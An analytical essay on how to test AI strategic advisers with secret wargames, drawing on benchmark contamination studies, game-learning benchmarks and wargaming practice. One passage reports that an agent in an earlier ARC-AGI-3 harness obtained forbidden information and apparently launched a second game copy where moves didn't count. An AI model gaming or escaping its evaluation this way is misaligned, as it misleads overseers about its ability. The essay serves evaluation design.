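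Epoch AI can look for such an advantage because it withholds some of the problems and solutions from OpenAI. According to its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI had all 290 problems in Tiers 1–3, the easier part, and solutions to 237 of them. In Tier 4, the hardest part, OpenAI had 28 of the 48 problems, with their solutions. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* gives a similar comparison for the earlier GPT-5.2 Pro.

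| Model and problems | Solved, where OpenAI had the solutions | Solved, where Epoch held them back |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% (5 of 28) | 50% (10 of 20) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |

In Tier 4, the models did much worse on the problems in the middle column. If OpenAI had trained them on the solutions, they should have done better on those problems. Epoch AI saw no evidence of overfitting in GPT-5.2 Pro's result, and neither of GPT-5.4 Pro's differences was statistically significant.

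This makes large-scale memorisation unlikely, but OpenAI's models could still have gained a smaller benefit from access. Having the solutions can hardly have made the models worse, so the Tier 4 problems that Epoch held back were probably easier for them, perhaps by chance, and this could hide a real advantage. Scoring a model from a company without access would help separate the two effects. If that model had the same gap between the two groups of problems, the gap would come from a difference in difficulty. If OpenAI's models did relatively better than that model on the problems OpenAI holds, access would be the likely reason.

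Tier 4 is no longer of much use for assessing the newest models. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed that GPT-6 Astra scored 98 per cent, which would leave about one problem unsolved and almost no room for a gap in scores.

Secrecy may also have let mistakes survive. In May 2026 Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version followed in June. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports errors in 42 per cent of the problems, of which Epoch corrected 135 and removed 12. All the scores in the table predate these corrections, which is another reason to interpret them cautiously.

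Publishing a test doesn't guarantee that people will find its errors quickly. SWE-bench Verified was public for eighteen months before OpenAI published its audit, and three experts had reviewed each problem beforehand. Even grade-school arithmetic problems need careful checking. Zhang and colleagues lost about a third of their initial 2,108 problems when a second person solved each one independently.

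Running a secret test also partly exposes it, because most leading models run on their developers' computers and the questions have to be sent there. Zhang and colleagues sent GSM1k to commercial models, trusting that the companies don't normally train on such material, but kept a few extra problems in reserve in case that trust was misplaced. After technical trouble, Epoch ran GPT-5.2 Pro by hand on the ChatGPT website, so the Tier 4 questions it was holding back from OpenAI went through OpenAI's service. Chollet and colleagues deal with this by keeping two sets of 120 puzzles, and call the one they have used with commercial models "semi-private".

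### Where the comparison with wargames holds

A model can learn a published wargame much as it can learn a published bug repair. Rulebooks, scenario descriptions and reports of past games are all text, and platforms such as MiaoSuan also store recordings of play. To check for this, organisers could use OpenAI's method and give an adviser the title and first page of Narrow Water, then ask what comes next. If the adviser produced the combat table, the game would not be secret. A blank response would be much weaker evidence that the game was secret, as Math-Shepherd's results suggest.

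Useful knowledge may also be public without the test's designer knowing. GPT-5.4 Pro solved a Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before, apparently by finding a 2011 paper that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author hadn't known about the paper. Similarly, a wargame designer could build a scenario around a clever way to break a blockade without knowing that a naval journal had described it years earlier.

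### Where it fails

A bug repair that worked once will work again on the same code, but a wargame strategy may not, because opponents react. Suppose an adviser has memorised a record of Narrow Water in which Sella won by sending a convoy in the second week. If Orrin's players mine the harbour in the first week this time, the rest of the record is of little use. Memorising individual runs is therefore less of a danger than memorising test questions. The greater danger is an adviser that has learned what stays the same from run to run, as with the convoy trick.

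A wargame also has no answer key to steal, which makes cheating harder but mistakes harder to find. If an umpire overestimates the effect of a naval blockade, no one can prove the error the way a mathematician can prove that a FrontierMath solution is wrong.

The lack of a right answer should also make dense coverage harder. The training cycle that the ARC Prize Foundation describes depends on a program that can check millions of solutions. Wargames with rigid adjudication have something close to this, because a computer can apply the combat table and count the ships that get through. A developer could generate thousands of such blockade games and train an adviser on the plans that worked. With a panel of human umpires, this would be far too slow and expensive.

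A developer could replace the umpires with a language model. The adviser would then learn what that model rewards, which may not be what works against a real opponent. The adviser might still do well in a secret game, especially if the organisers also used a language model to decide the results.

The number of problems or games also matters. Zhang and colleagues could detect a drop of 8 per cent in their arithmetic study because they had 1,205 new problems. With that many, the margin of error on a score of around 80 per cent is only about two points either way. For an adviser that wins half of 12 independent games, it is nearly 30 points. Even with 48 problems, GPT-5.4 Pro's 30-point gap in Tier 4 was not statistically significant. An organiser who compared an adviser's results on six published games and six secret ones would almost certainly miss a drop of 8 per cent.

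Privileged access also does more damage when a test is small. A developer that has seen one of four designs has seen a quarter of the test. This could easily happen if a defence ministry hired the same contractor to build the adviser and run the games. Organisers can reduce the risk by refusing money from developers, getting agreements in writing, and keeping some designs from everyone who works on the adviser. These precautions matter more than looking for suspicious scores, because a handful of games would rarely reveal them.

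The greatest threat to a secret wargame is dense coverage, in which an AI adviser practises on many games similar to the secret one. Secrecy doesn't prevent this, because a developer can do it without a leak, using similar games and an easy way to judge them. Nobody has yet shown that this works for strategic advice, and the evidence from the ARC puzzles is only suggestive. Heavy practice can also be useful if it helps the adviser in a real crisis. But the secret game may resemble the practice games more closely than a real crisis does, with the same tidy turns, known objectives and umpires who reward a firm response. An adviser could then win the secret game and still give bad advice in a real crisis.

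## Must the rules be new, or is a new scenario enough?

An organiser with a working wargame can test an adviser on something unseen by writing a new scenario, which is much less work than inventing another game. Inventing a game is worth the extra work only if an adviser would otherwise score higher because it already knows the rules. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of new scenarios and new rules for testing strategic advisers. But researchers have tested AI agents, which make the moves themselves, on new maps, new scenarios, changed rules and entirely new games.

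### New maps

*GVGAI-LLM* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on 118 simple video games, many modelled on existing arcade games. At each step the model receives the rules in plain English and the board as a grid of text characters, then picks a move. It has no record of its earlier moves. GPT-4o-mini played all 118 games and won about 10 per cent of the time. Nine models, none among today's strongest, then played six of the games.

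Two of the six games, Sokoban and RealSokoban, have the same rules. The player pushes boxes onto marked squares, and a careless push can leave a box stuck for good. A program generated the Sokoban levels, while people designed the RealSokoban levels for a separate puzzle collection. Gemini 3 Flash won 68 per cent of its Sokoban runs and 4 per cent of its RealSokoban runs. One of the DeepSeek models dropped from 56 to 24 per cent.

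The levels that people designed are also harder and need longer plans, so these drops don't by themselves show that the models couldn't cope with new maps. A search program called olets, which tries out possible moves and has no training text to remember, fell from 24 per cent to zero. Harder puzzles must explain its drop and probably explain most of the models' drops too. A lower score on new material is therefore weak evidence of overfitting unless someone has checked that the new material is no harder than the old, as Zhang and colleagues did for their arithmetic problems.

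### New scenarios under known rules

*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest with secret scenarios, held in 2024 as part of the machine learning conference NeurIPS. Twenty-five teams entered agents for five text-based social games. The games involve merchants haggling over the price of fruit, workers deciding whether to strike, two villages negotiating an alliance against raiders, friends choosing a pub, and contestants on a reality show. A language model acts as game master and decides what happens, like an umpire in a wargame with free adjudication.

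Every agent in the contest ran on the same small language model, Gemma 2 9B. The teams wrote only the code around it, such as its memory and the questions it had to consider before acting. For two months they could submit an agent once a day and see its score on public scenarios. The organisers then ran the final versions on 14 scenarios the teams had not seen. The five sets of rules stayed the same, but the time, place, number of players and other characters changed.

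In the final test, the agents averaged 0.426 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only five did significantly better than a simple baseline agent. The agents did worse in scenarios that called for persuasion or negotiation, which is discouraging for their use as advisers in a diplomatic crisis. Several entrants reported that their agents had scored markedly higher during development, which Smith and colleagues think may indicate overfitting to the development scenarios.

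The reported drop is weak evidence, because it rests on what entrants said and the contest report doesn't set the two scores side by side. There are also several other explanations:

- All the organisers' characters in the development scenarios were inclined to cooperate, while some in the final scenarios were not. An agent could do worse because the task had changed, without having overfitted to anything.
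- The organisers changed the evaluation model during the contest, and participants complained that this upset their comparisons.
- Settings varied at random between scenarios, so raw scores from different scenarios aren't comparable.
- A team that keeps the best of many noisy scores should expect a lower one next time, even if the agent is just as good.

In the contest's last round, the leading agents played against each other. The agent that had come first in the secret scenarios came last of six on the organisers' main rating, below the baseline, and the agent that had come fourth won. The main rating is noisy when agents are close, and three other ways of counting put the former leader fourth. Still, an agent that handled the organisers' characters well did not necessarily handle its strongest rivals well.

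All 14 secret scenarios used rules that the teams had studied for two months, so the contest can't show how the agents would have done under unfamiliar rules. The organisers would have needed a secret sixth game to test that.

### What is knowing the rules worth?

*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring how much familiarity with the rules helps. It introduces 20 text games with hidden rules, some of which defy common sense. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player get promoted, while hard work doesn't. The agent plays each game several times and has to work out the rules from what happens.

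In half of the games, the situation changes from one play to the next, but the rules don't. For example, in one called Poisoner, the agent chooses dishes for a king, who accepts or refuses them. The menu is different each time, but the king's tastes stay the same. This is close to running new scenarios under one wargame design.

The researchers had Claude Opus 5 play each of these games ten times, with and without a record of its earlier plays. A score of 100 is roughly the best possible result. The model's scores fell by 0.41 points per play without the record but rose by 2.88 points per play with it, a gain of about 26 points between the first play and the tenth. The model had never seen the later situations, so most of that gain presumably came from what it had learned about the rules.

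The size of the advantage might be quite different for a wargame adviser, because organisers give every player the rulebook, whereas finding the rules is a large part of the work in these games. But an adviser that has practised under the rules would still know quirks, such as the convoy trick in Narrow Water, that a new reader of the rulebook could easily miss.

The researchers also compared games that repeated the same situation every time with versions in which the situation changed. Seven of the nine agents improved more slowly when the situation changed. Claude Sonnet 5 gained 4.90 points per play in the repeated version and 2.23 in the changing one. The difference was much smaller for Claude Opus 5, which gained 4.10 and 3.51 points respectively. The two agents that showed no slowdown were one using Qwen 3.8 Max and OpenAI's coding tool Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol.

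The records of play suggest why the agents differed. In one game, the player must please a series of bosses. In one run, Opus 5 applied a rule it had learned from earlier bosses to new ones, while Sonnet 5 tested each new boss's preferences from scratch. In one Poisoner run, the much weaker GPT-5 Mini kept serving whichever dish came first on the menu.

A weak agent therefore loses much of what it learned from old scenarios when it faces a new one. A strong agent keeps more, because it has learned the rule and not just the winning move. So new scenarios are least effective at removing the benefit of familiarity for the strongest systems, which are the ones a government would most want to test. The evidence is limited to three trials per game, and nobody has repeated the comparison with human opponents.

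### Changed rules in the same family

The best-known case of a program facing changed rules in a wargame is Eurisko, written by the Stanford computer scientist Douglas Lenat. He gave it the rules of a tournament for Traveller, a science-fiction game. Each entrant designed a fleet of warships on a fixed budget and then fought the other fleets. According to Lenat's 1983 article *EURISKO*, the program simulated battles, revised its designs and arrived at a large fleet of slow, heavily armed ships. This fleet won the 1981 tournament. The organisers changed the rules for 1982, and Eurisko won again.

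The second win suggests that Eurisko hadn't just found one lucky fleet. But Lenat had the new rules before the 1982 tournament and could run the program on them, so the event tested how well he and Eurisko could search a rulebook for weaknesses when they had time. Lenat regularly went through the program's results and removed the ideas he thought were bad, and he gave himself about 60 per cent of the credit for winning.

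Publishing a revised rulebook a few weeks before a test would give an adviser's developers the same opportunity to prepare. To test the adviser rather than its developers' preparation, organisers have to keep the rule changes secret until play begins.

### Wholly new games

*ARC-AGI-3* describes games in which the player has to discover the rules by trying things, because nobody explains the goal or what the controls do. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured squares and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a square. Each game has several levels. The first is easy and introduces the basic idea, and later levels combine what the player has learned so far.

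The ARC Prize Foundation divided its 135 games into three sets. It published 25 to show people the format, and kept 55 semi-private for testing commercial models and 55 fully private for its competition. The earlier ARC-AGI-2 had roughly ten public puzzles for every private one. The private games are harder than the public ones and mostly work differently, so someone who has mastered all 25 public games knows the controls but few of the private games' rules. The Foundation also required every game to be unlike existing video games and unlike the other games in the set of 135.

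The Foundation says humans can solve all of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each game completed it the first time they encountered it. An average person might therefore fail many of them.

An AI's score depends on how many levels it completes and how many moves it takes. For each level, the Foundation divides a human baseline number of moves by the AI's number and squares the result, so an AI that takes twice as many moves as the baseline gets 25 per cent for that level. Later levels count for more.

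When the Foundation released the games in March 2026, the best score on the semi-private set was 0.50 per cent, by Claude Opus 4.6. In July, the Foundation's report *Claude Opus 5* put the newer model at 30.16 per cent. In September, its report *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave two scores for Astra from the same day, 62.7 per cent with the Foundation's Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with its Provider Adapter harness. A harness is the software that passes observations to a model, manages its record of the game and carries out its moves. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for managing a long record, and the Foundation uses the Standard score to compare Astra with other models.

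A score of 62.7 per cent is high under this formula. A system could reach it by finishing every level with about 26 per cent more moves than the human baseline, or by finishing fewer levels more efficiently. The same model's scores differed by 37 points between the two harnesses, so remembering what has already happened seems to be a large part of coping with an unfamiliar game. Organisers testing a strategic adviser should therefore test the whole product the client would use, including its memory, and not just the model.

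The reason scores rose so quickly in six months is less clear. The models may have become much better at learning new rules. Developers may also have trained them on many similar games, as the Foundation suspects happened with its earlier puzzles. The Foundation tries to discount such preparation in its official scores, but it can't see what a company trained its model on. Both explanations are probably partly true.

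### Does preparation carry over to a new game?

Before the launch, the Foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tried the harnesses on other public games that the researchers hadn't seen. A harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one unseen game. On another unseen game, the model scored 0.0 per cent with or without the harness.

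The two results show that preparation on a few games can help greatly in one new game and not at all in another. The Foundation goes too far in concluding that a harness's performance on games its builders have seen does not carry over to unseen ones, since the 97.1 per cent came from a game outside the original three. An organiser who held back only one design might choose either kind of game.

By July 2026 an agent could complete the entire public set. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) compared four versions of a coding agent that writes down its theory of each game and revises it during play. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the version that also checked its theory against everything it had seen so far completed every level, with about 99 per cent of the maximum efficiency score. Rodionov claims success only on the public set, because OpenAI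 released the model after the games were public and nobody tested the agent on hidden ones.

Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16 per cent on the semi-private set in the same month. The models and harnesses were different and the public games are easier, so the gap does not show how much having seen the games helps. To measure that, someone would have to run the same agent on both sets and correct for the difference in difficulty.

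Rodionov tried to keep the agent from recognising the public games by giving it no general internet access and keeping the games' names and any mention of ARC out of its files. In earlier, less secure versions, an agent once obtained information it wasn't supposed to have, and in another case an agent apparently started a second copy of the game, where moves didn't count towards its score. A wargame adviser with access to a computer might do the same with a digital combat table.

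Wholly new games can also expose an adviser's habit of treating unfamiliar problems as familiar ones, which new scenarios tend to hide. Rodionov cites an ARC Prize analysis of 160 records of play by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. In some, the agent mistook the new game for a familiar one and applied the wrong idea. In others, it completed an early level without learning the rule it would need later. An adviser that has learned to see every crisis as a blockade would do well in each new Narrow Water scenario, because the comparison is sound there. Its mistake would show only in a game where large convoys don't help.

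### How well do the best agents now learn new rules?

*Learn2Play Bench* reports more recent scores and compares them with people's. Between 21 and 30 college students played each of the 20 games.

| Player | Best score, averaged over games | Score across all attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Best student in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in OpenCode | 80.1 | 61.0 |
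| GPT-6 Astra in OpenCode | 76.2 | 56.1 |
| Average student | 43.6 | 31.2 |

Claude Code and OpenCode are harnesses for coding agents. The top row combines the best student result in each game. These results may come from different students, so the row is a demanding standard for any one agent. The best agents come close to it on their best attempts and beat it across all attempts. They also do nearly twice as well as the average student. These results show that language models are not helpless when the rules are new.

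However, the agents had five attempts at most of the games and ten at the hardest, while a cabinet in a crisis gets only one. The middle column in particular overstates the ability of any player who eventually finds a good approach. In a six-turn wargame, an adviser sees the consequences of its advice five times before its last recommendation, but by then an early mistake may have started a war.

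Learning the rules also doesn't guarantee a good plan. In the game Haunted Inn, the player assigns guests to rooms, and some combinations are dangerous. In one run, Claude Opus 5 correctly stated the relevant dangers, then filled the rooms one guest at a time until a later guest had nowhere safe to stay. On the next attempt, it kept some rooms free. A strategic adviser that knows all the rules could make a similar mistake by committing all of Sella's escorts in the second week.

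### The nuclear crisis that changed with its objective

The games described so far have an automatic score or a set of social rules that a language model applies. An experiment by League and Dawson, published in the national-security magazine War on the Rocks in September 2026, is closer to the crises a strategic adviser would face. AI players controlled Red and Blue, two nuclear-armed states with a long-standing border dispute. In an earlier study by Kenneth Payne, AI players had used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of simulations, and League and Dawson expected a similar result.

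They ran three versions of their game:

- In the first, the players set their own aims. They staged nuclear demonstrations but found ways out of the crisis and avoided war.
- In the second, Red also had new tactical nuclear weapons. The players again avoided war, this time without the demonstrations.
- In the third, Red had an explicit objective, which was to settle the dispute on its own terms. This time the players used nuclear weapons.

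League and Dawson suggest that escalation in such games may depend on the objectives players receive rather than on a tendency in the models themselves. They say this tentatively because they had only three cases and a few runs of each. Their game also differed from Payne's in at least two ways, and they don't know which mattered. Payne's players had specified goals and chose from a menu of moves, while League and Dawson's players had no set goals at first and could describe any move they liked.

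The third version could count as a new scenario or a new design. Red's objective is part of the scenario, but whether players are given their aims or choose them is a rule of the game, and League and Dawson changed both at once. The menu of moves is clearly part of the design. A useful follow-up would give Red a mild objective, such as keeping the border quiet for a year. If Red then stayed peaceful, the content of the original objective would be the likelier cause of the earlier escalation. If Red still escalated, merely having an objective might be enough to cause it.

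An organiser who had changed only the forces would have run League and Dawson's first two versions, seen peaceful outcomes in both and perhaps concluded that the models were cautious, so the third version would have been a surprise. In Ricci's matches, too, the launch rules were much of the reason the nuclear bomb decided so many games. Both experiments had AI players instead of advisers, but an adviser's score could depend on the same features. An adviser that always recommends patience would look wise in the first two versions but might leave Blue unprepared in the third.

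League and Dawson also warn against treating many runs as a remedy. They compare it to weighing a steak a hundred times with the butcher's thumb on the scale, which gives a precise but wrong answer. They mean repeated runs of one model, but the warning also applies to a wargame's design. For example, a combat table that favours convoys will still favour them across fifty scenarios.

### Are new scenarios enough for the strongest models?

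The objection to keeping whole game designs secret is that the strongest models may now learn rules so quickly that a new design tests nothing beyond what a new scenario would. The scores from ARC-AGI-3 and *Learn2Play Bench* give this some support. Agents in both had to discover the rules themselves, while a wargame adviser can read them. A current model could probably play most new wargames competently after reading the rulebook once.

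Even so, an adviser can be good at learning new rules and still have an advantage under rules it already knows. Claude Opus 5 did well in games that were new to it, but it also gained about 26 points from experience when the rules stayed the same and only the situation changed. Its score under familiar rules would reflect both general skill and that experience, and changing only the scenario can't show the organiser how much each contributed.

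The evidence for quick learning also comes mostly from games with fast, reliable feedback. An agent that serves the king a dish he dislikes finds out immediately, but when an adviser recommends a blockade, the other side may wait three turns to respond or may pretend the blockade is working. An agent that quickly learns fixed rules won't necessarily learn how a particular group of people will behave. This limits what we can infer about wargames from the scores, as much for new scenarios as for new designs.

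A direct test would need two versions of the same adviser, one tuned on Narrow Water and one not. Both would advise teams in a new Narrow Water scenario and in an unrelated secret game. Suppose that the advised teams beat the unadvised teams by these margins, measured in objectives met:

| Version of the adviser | New Narrow Water scenario | Unrelated secret game |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned on Narrow Water | 1.4 | 0.8 |
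| Not tuned | 0.9 | 0.8 |

In these invented figures, the tuned version leads by 0.5 objectives in the new scenario but has no lead in the unrelated game. Its lead would therefore have come from knowing Narrow Water, and testing it only on the new scenario would have made it look better than it was. Had it also led by 0.5 in the unrelated game, the tuning would have taught it something more general, and the new scenario alone would have given the right answer. The comparison also controls for difficulty, since both versions play the same two games.

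Until somebody runs such a test, the choice should depend on what the adviser's developers have had access to. If they could have practised on a rulebook, a new scenario for it is a poor measure of general skill, especially for stronger models. If they have never seen the rulebook, its secrecy makes new scenarios useful, and organisers can write several to learn more from each rulebook they design.

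Known rules are appropriate when the client's own work has fixed rules. A navy that wants help scheduling convoys under its standing procedures should test an adviser on new schedules under the same procedures, because knowing them well is part of the job. A cabinet facing an unexpected blockade has no fixed rules to follow, so its adviser should have to show that it can work without familiar rules.

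## How do shared designers and doctrine leak a secret game?

Leakage is any route by which information about a secret test reaches the AI system or its developers. The most obvious route is someone copying the rulebook. Even if nobody does, an AI adviser can pick up a good deal about the game by practising on other games by the same designer or reading the same manuals as the umpires. These indirect routes are harder to close than theft because they don't require anyone to break a rule.

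### Designers' habits

Someone who designs several games will probably repeat herself. Suppose the designer of Narrow Water always ends her games after six turns and counts the points then. A reckless attack on the sixth turn is a good bet, because losses that would come later don't affect the score. An adviser that had practised on her earlier games could learn to recommend such an attack, and the advice would still work in her next game, even with a new map, new countries and a new combat table.

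There seem to be no measurements of this effect in wargames, but Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, measured something similar in three language tests written by paid online workers. For one of them, OpenBookQA, 84 people wrote 5,457 science questions, and one person wrote about a quarter of them. They trained BERT, a small language model by today's standards, to answer the questions, and its accuracy rose from 52.2 to 56.4 per cent when they included each writer's identity with the question. BERT could often identify the most prolific writer from the questions alone.

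The researchers then tested BERT on questions by people whose work it had not seen. On questions from five groups of OpenBookQA's less prolific writers, its accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than on a random sample of the same size. BERT had apparently learned, in part, how certain people write questions, which didn't help it answer anyone else's.

Some people may write harder questions, so Geva and colleagues ran a further check on the most prolific writers. They moved 10 to 30 percent of one writer's questions into the training set and removed others to keep its size the same. In the OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA datasets, accuracy on that writer's remaining questions rose quickly, by 10 to 20 points. If the questions had just been hard, a few examples should not have helped so much. The change was marginal in MNLI, which has over 400,000 examples by 380 people. The researchers think its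 size and wider spread of writers may explain the difference.

An experiment with BERT can't show how much current models depend on an author's habits. The comparison with wargames is also loose, because rulebooks are much longer than exam questions and each author writes far fewer of them. But the effect was strongest where a few people had written most of the material, and professional wargaming also depends on a few people.

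### A small profession

In *Forging Wargamers*, a collection of essays on wargaming education, Bae (2022) warns that the field could become "increasingly small and insular" because it has no established way of training newcomers. Only a handful of military colleges and universities teach game design. In one chapter, Natalia Wojtowicz reports that 24 people surveyed at the field's main conference in 2021 said wargaming was in their job description and that they worked on it full-time. About 450 people attended but few answered the survey, so the true number is probably higher.

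In another chapter, the US Army officer Paul Kearney writes that most new designers come from hobby gaming and then train on the job under more experienced colleagues. The experienced designers work mostly in war colleges and a few research centres. Two design teams with different employers may therefore have learned from the same teacher or grown up playing the same commercial games.

Some professional games are adapted from commercial ones. In Bae's collection, Timothy Smith describes a course for US naval intelligence analysts that uses a modified version of Axis and Allies, a board game about the Second World War. Smith's version lets a submarine under attack break off contact after the attacker's first roll of the dice, but an attacking submarine still follows the commercial rules. Borrowing does no harm in a classroom, but if organisers used this version as a secret test, an adviser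 that had practised on Axis and Allies would have an advantage.

Games for analysis also build on each other. The designers of the US Navy's May 2022 logistics game used results from an earlier game in the same series and from two others at the Center for Naval Analyses, according to the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) in *Additional Actions Could Enhance DOD's Wargaming Efforts* (2023). The GAO also found ten guides to good wargaming in use across the Department of Defense, with 13 principles in common. Shared principles are a weaker link than shared rules, because two designers can follow the same advice and produce very different games.

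Games by unconnected designers can still share an opponent. Officials told GAO that they had trouble finding qualified experts to play the adversary, and the few available experts take part in many games. If one of them usually backs down when a fleet appears, an adviser could learn to recommend sending the fleet, regardless of who designed the game. Organisers who use different designers should therefore also use different people as opponents.

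Language models could become another shared designer. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, recommend using them to write scenarios, check the scenarios for inconsistencies and help umpires judge unusual moves. This would save a lot of work, but if several teams used the same model, its patterns could appear in all their games, and an adviser built on that model might predict them unusually well. Organisers can reduce the risk by recording which models the designers used and by choosing design models that differ from those the advisers are built on.

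### How different are two games?

A single in-house studio made all the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games, public and private, and its developers worked best with three or four games in progress at once, so the studio had good reason to worry about games being too similar. It reviewed each idea before anyone built it, and *ARC-AGI-3* describes the practical test it used to decide whether two games were too alike.

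The test compares the lengths of computer programs. One program solves game A, another solves game B, and a third solves both. If *L* is a program's length, the games are probably too similar when

*L*(A and B) ≤ ½ × [*L*(A) + *L*(B)].

Suppose the program written to solve each game is 200 lines long. If a single program of 180 lines can solve both, the games fail the test because the same idea solves both. If the joint program needs 250 lines, they pass.

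In the second case, though, the two solutions share 150 of their 200 lines, so the test is lenient. A program that solves both games also solves the harder one, so it can't be shorter than the shortest program for that game. If the separate programs are already as short as possible, the joint program can be half their combined length only when both are equally long and the second game adds nothing new. In practice, the test catches pairs where a shorter general method can replace two long, specific solutions. Passing it is therefore only weak evidence that two games are different, though failing it is a good reason to reject a game.

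Wargames need another test, because no program can solve a game in which people choose the opposing moves and umpires judge the results. Organisers could ask people who have played Narrow Water many times to write a page of advice on how to win it, then give that page to fresh teams playing the new game. Other teams would play with a page written by experts on the new game, a page of general advice such as keeping a reserve, or no page at all.

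Suppose general advice helps teams meet 0.3 more objectives than having no page, the Narrow Water page 0.9 more, and the new game's own page 1.2 more. Subtracting the 0.3 that general advice provides leaves 0.6 for the Narrow Water page and 0.9 for the new game's page. The old game's page would then supply two-thirds of the benefit beyond general advice, so the new game would be mostly a repeat of the old one. If the Narrow Water page helped no more than general advice, the organisers could be fairly confident that the convoy trick and similar tricks had not carried over to the new game.

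This test needs many players, and each of them learns something about the secret game. Organisers could run it with AI players first. That would probably reveal a borrowed combat table, but it might miss a similarity that matters only when people negotiate.

An easier check would be to mix up anonymous rulebooks and ask experienced designers which ones came from the same team. If they can tell, an AI adviser may be able to as well. But recognising a designer's style, such as a habit of writing long weather reports, doesn't always help a player win.

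### What umpires have read

Doctrine is an armed force's official guidance on how to plan and fight. Officers who act as umpires have studied it for years, and much of it is public, so it is probably in the training data of large language models too. An AI adviser can therefore predict much of what the umpires will find convincing before it has any information about the game.

In MilBench, the oral examination of four AI systems at the US Army War College, one panel asked Claude to name the key thinkers behind US counterinsurgency strategy in Iraq. Its answer included John Nagl, who was on the panel, though Boyce and colleagues report that Claude was unaware of this. The answer was reasonable because Nagl has written a book on counterinsurgency. Every panel gave Claude top grades, and there is no sign that naming an examiner helped. But a system that has learned from an examiner's published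 work could also repeat his own arguments to him, and he would probably find them persuasive.

The examination also rewarded doctrine directly. The grading criteria included the use of ideas from the college's courses, and the examiners noticed at once when Gemini gave the wrong name for the US forces' joint warfighting concept. In a wargame with free adjudication, an umpire might similarly trust a plan more because it uses the right terms in the right order, even if a less orthodox plan would work better.

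The amount of public writing on a subject may also influence advice. When examiners let the systems choose a US regional command to discuss, all four chose the Indo-Pacific. Boyce and colleagues think this is probably because so much public material exists on that region. The choice could also be sound, since many human strategists would make it.

Panda and Reddie see a similar problem in writing on nuclear strategy. The classic works are mostly about threats and resolve. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on opponents believing them. Officials and experts often express more doubt in private, but those discussions mostly don't reach the models' training data. Panda and Reddie offer this as a plausible reason why models escalate in simulated crises, but haven't tested it. They expect models to absorb their article too,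 and encourage strategists to write more about de-escalation.

How much an adviser gains from its reading may depend on who the umpires are. It would share many assumptions with umpires who know nuclear strategy from books, but it might misjudge former officials who remember how reluctant their colleagues were in private. Organisers could check for this by having both kinds of umpire judge the same plans separately. If an adviser's plans did much better with the umpires who learned from books, it would probably be benefiting from shared reading.

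### When knowing doctrine is part of the job

Calling this leakage may seem unfair, because a good adviser ought to know doctrine. Sella's admirals will carry out a plan faster if it uses the procedures they have trained with. One MilBench examiner said that the college's students "should sound like they've been educated here". By that standard, an AI system that knows the doctrine is properly prepared.

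This objection is right about knowledge but doesn't settle what the score means. A plan that follows doctrine may succeed because it works against the opponent or because the umpires believe in the doctrine, and most games can't distinguish the two. Organisers could do so by running pairs of games in which the same doctrine succeeds in one and fails in the other.

Suppose Sella's doctrine recommends large convoys with strong escorts. In one game, Orrin's patrol boats attack merchant ships that sail alone, and convoys work. In the other, the briefing mentions that the insurers will cancel cover for any ship that sails with warships. The shipowners then keep their vessels in port, and a large convoy has nothing to escort. These invented figures show how many more objectives advised teams might meet than unadvised ones:

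| Adviser | Convoys work | Convoys fail |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats doctrine | 1.0 | −0.6 |
| Knows doctrine and when to drop it | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Doesn't know doctrine | 0.1 | 0.7 |

The test needs both games because the one in which convoys work can't distinguish an adviser that repeats doctrine from one that understands it. In the other game alone, an adviser that had no information about convoys would look as good as one that could identify when to abandon them.

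Before play starts, the designers have to write down what the insurers will do. Otherwise, umpires who believe in convoys may decide that the shipowners would sail after all. Experienced planners should also try the games first, because if they all miss the clue about insurance, the game is more of a riddle than a test of judgement. The organisers should use both games where doctrine works and games where it fails, in an unpredictable order. If doctrine always failed in secret tests, developers would soon tune their advisers to contradict it.

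The comparison only shows whether an adviser can use doctrine sensibly. The organisers would still have to keep both games secret, because a developer who had seen them could train an adviser to do well in each.

### Players and reports

People who have played a secret game can describe it to others. In the first section's example, ten teams played with an adviser and ten without. With five people per team, that comparison alone would reveal the game to 100 players, not counting opponents and umpires. Most of them would not want to help a developer, but some might later work for one, teach a class about the game or reuse its best ideas in games they design.

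Written reports spread a game's details more widely. The US Marine Corps plans to publish unclassified versions of the reports on all its service-level wargames within 90 days of each game, according to GAO. Final reports describe a game's design, how it went and what the analysts concluded, and organisers may also keep data on each side's forces. These reports and data would give an adviser's developers much of what they need to build a practice version of the game.

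The auditors found Department of Defense wargame records scattered across several systems and recommended common standards for reporting and sharing them, and the department agreed. Their reasoning is sound for ordinary wargames, because designers who can't see earlier games repeat work and miss useful lessons. But a secret test would need an exemption from sharing requirements, such as the rule that sponsors who receive money from the department's Wargaming Incentive Fund must upload information about their games to a shared repository.

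At the time of the audit, this repository would not have been a very effective source of leaks because its entries were incomplete, it held information only up to the secret level, and several wargaming officials didn't know it existed. But an organiser shouldn't rely on poor record-keeping to protect a test, especially when the department has agreed to improve its records.

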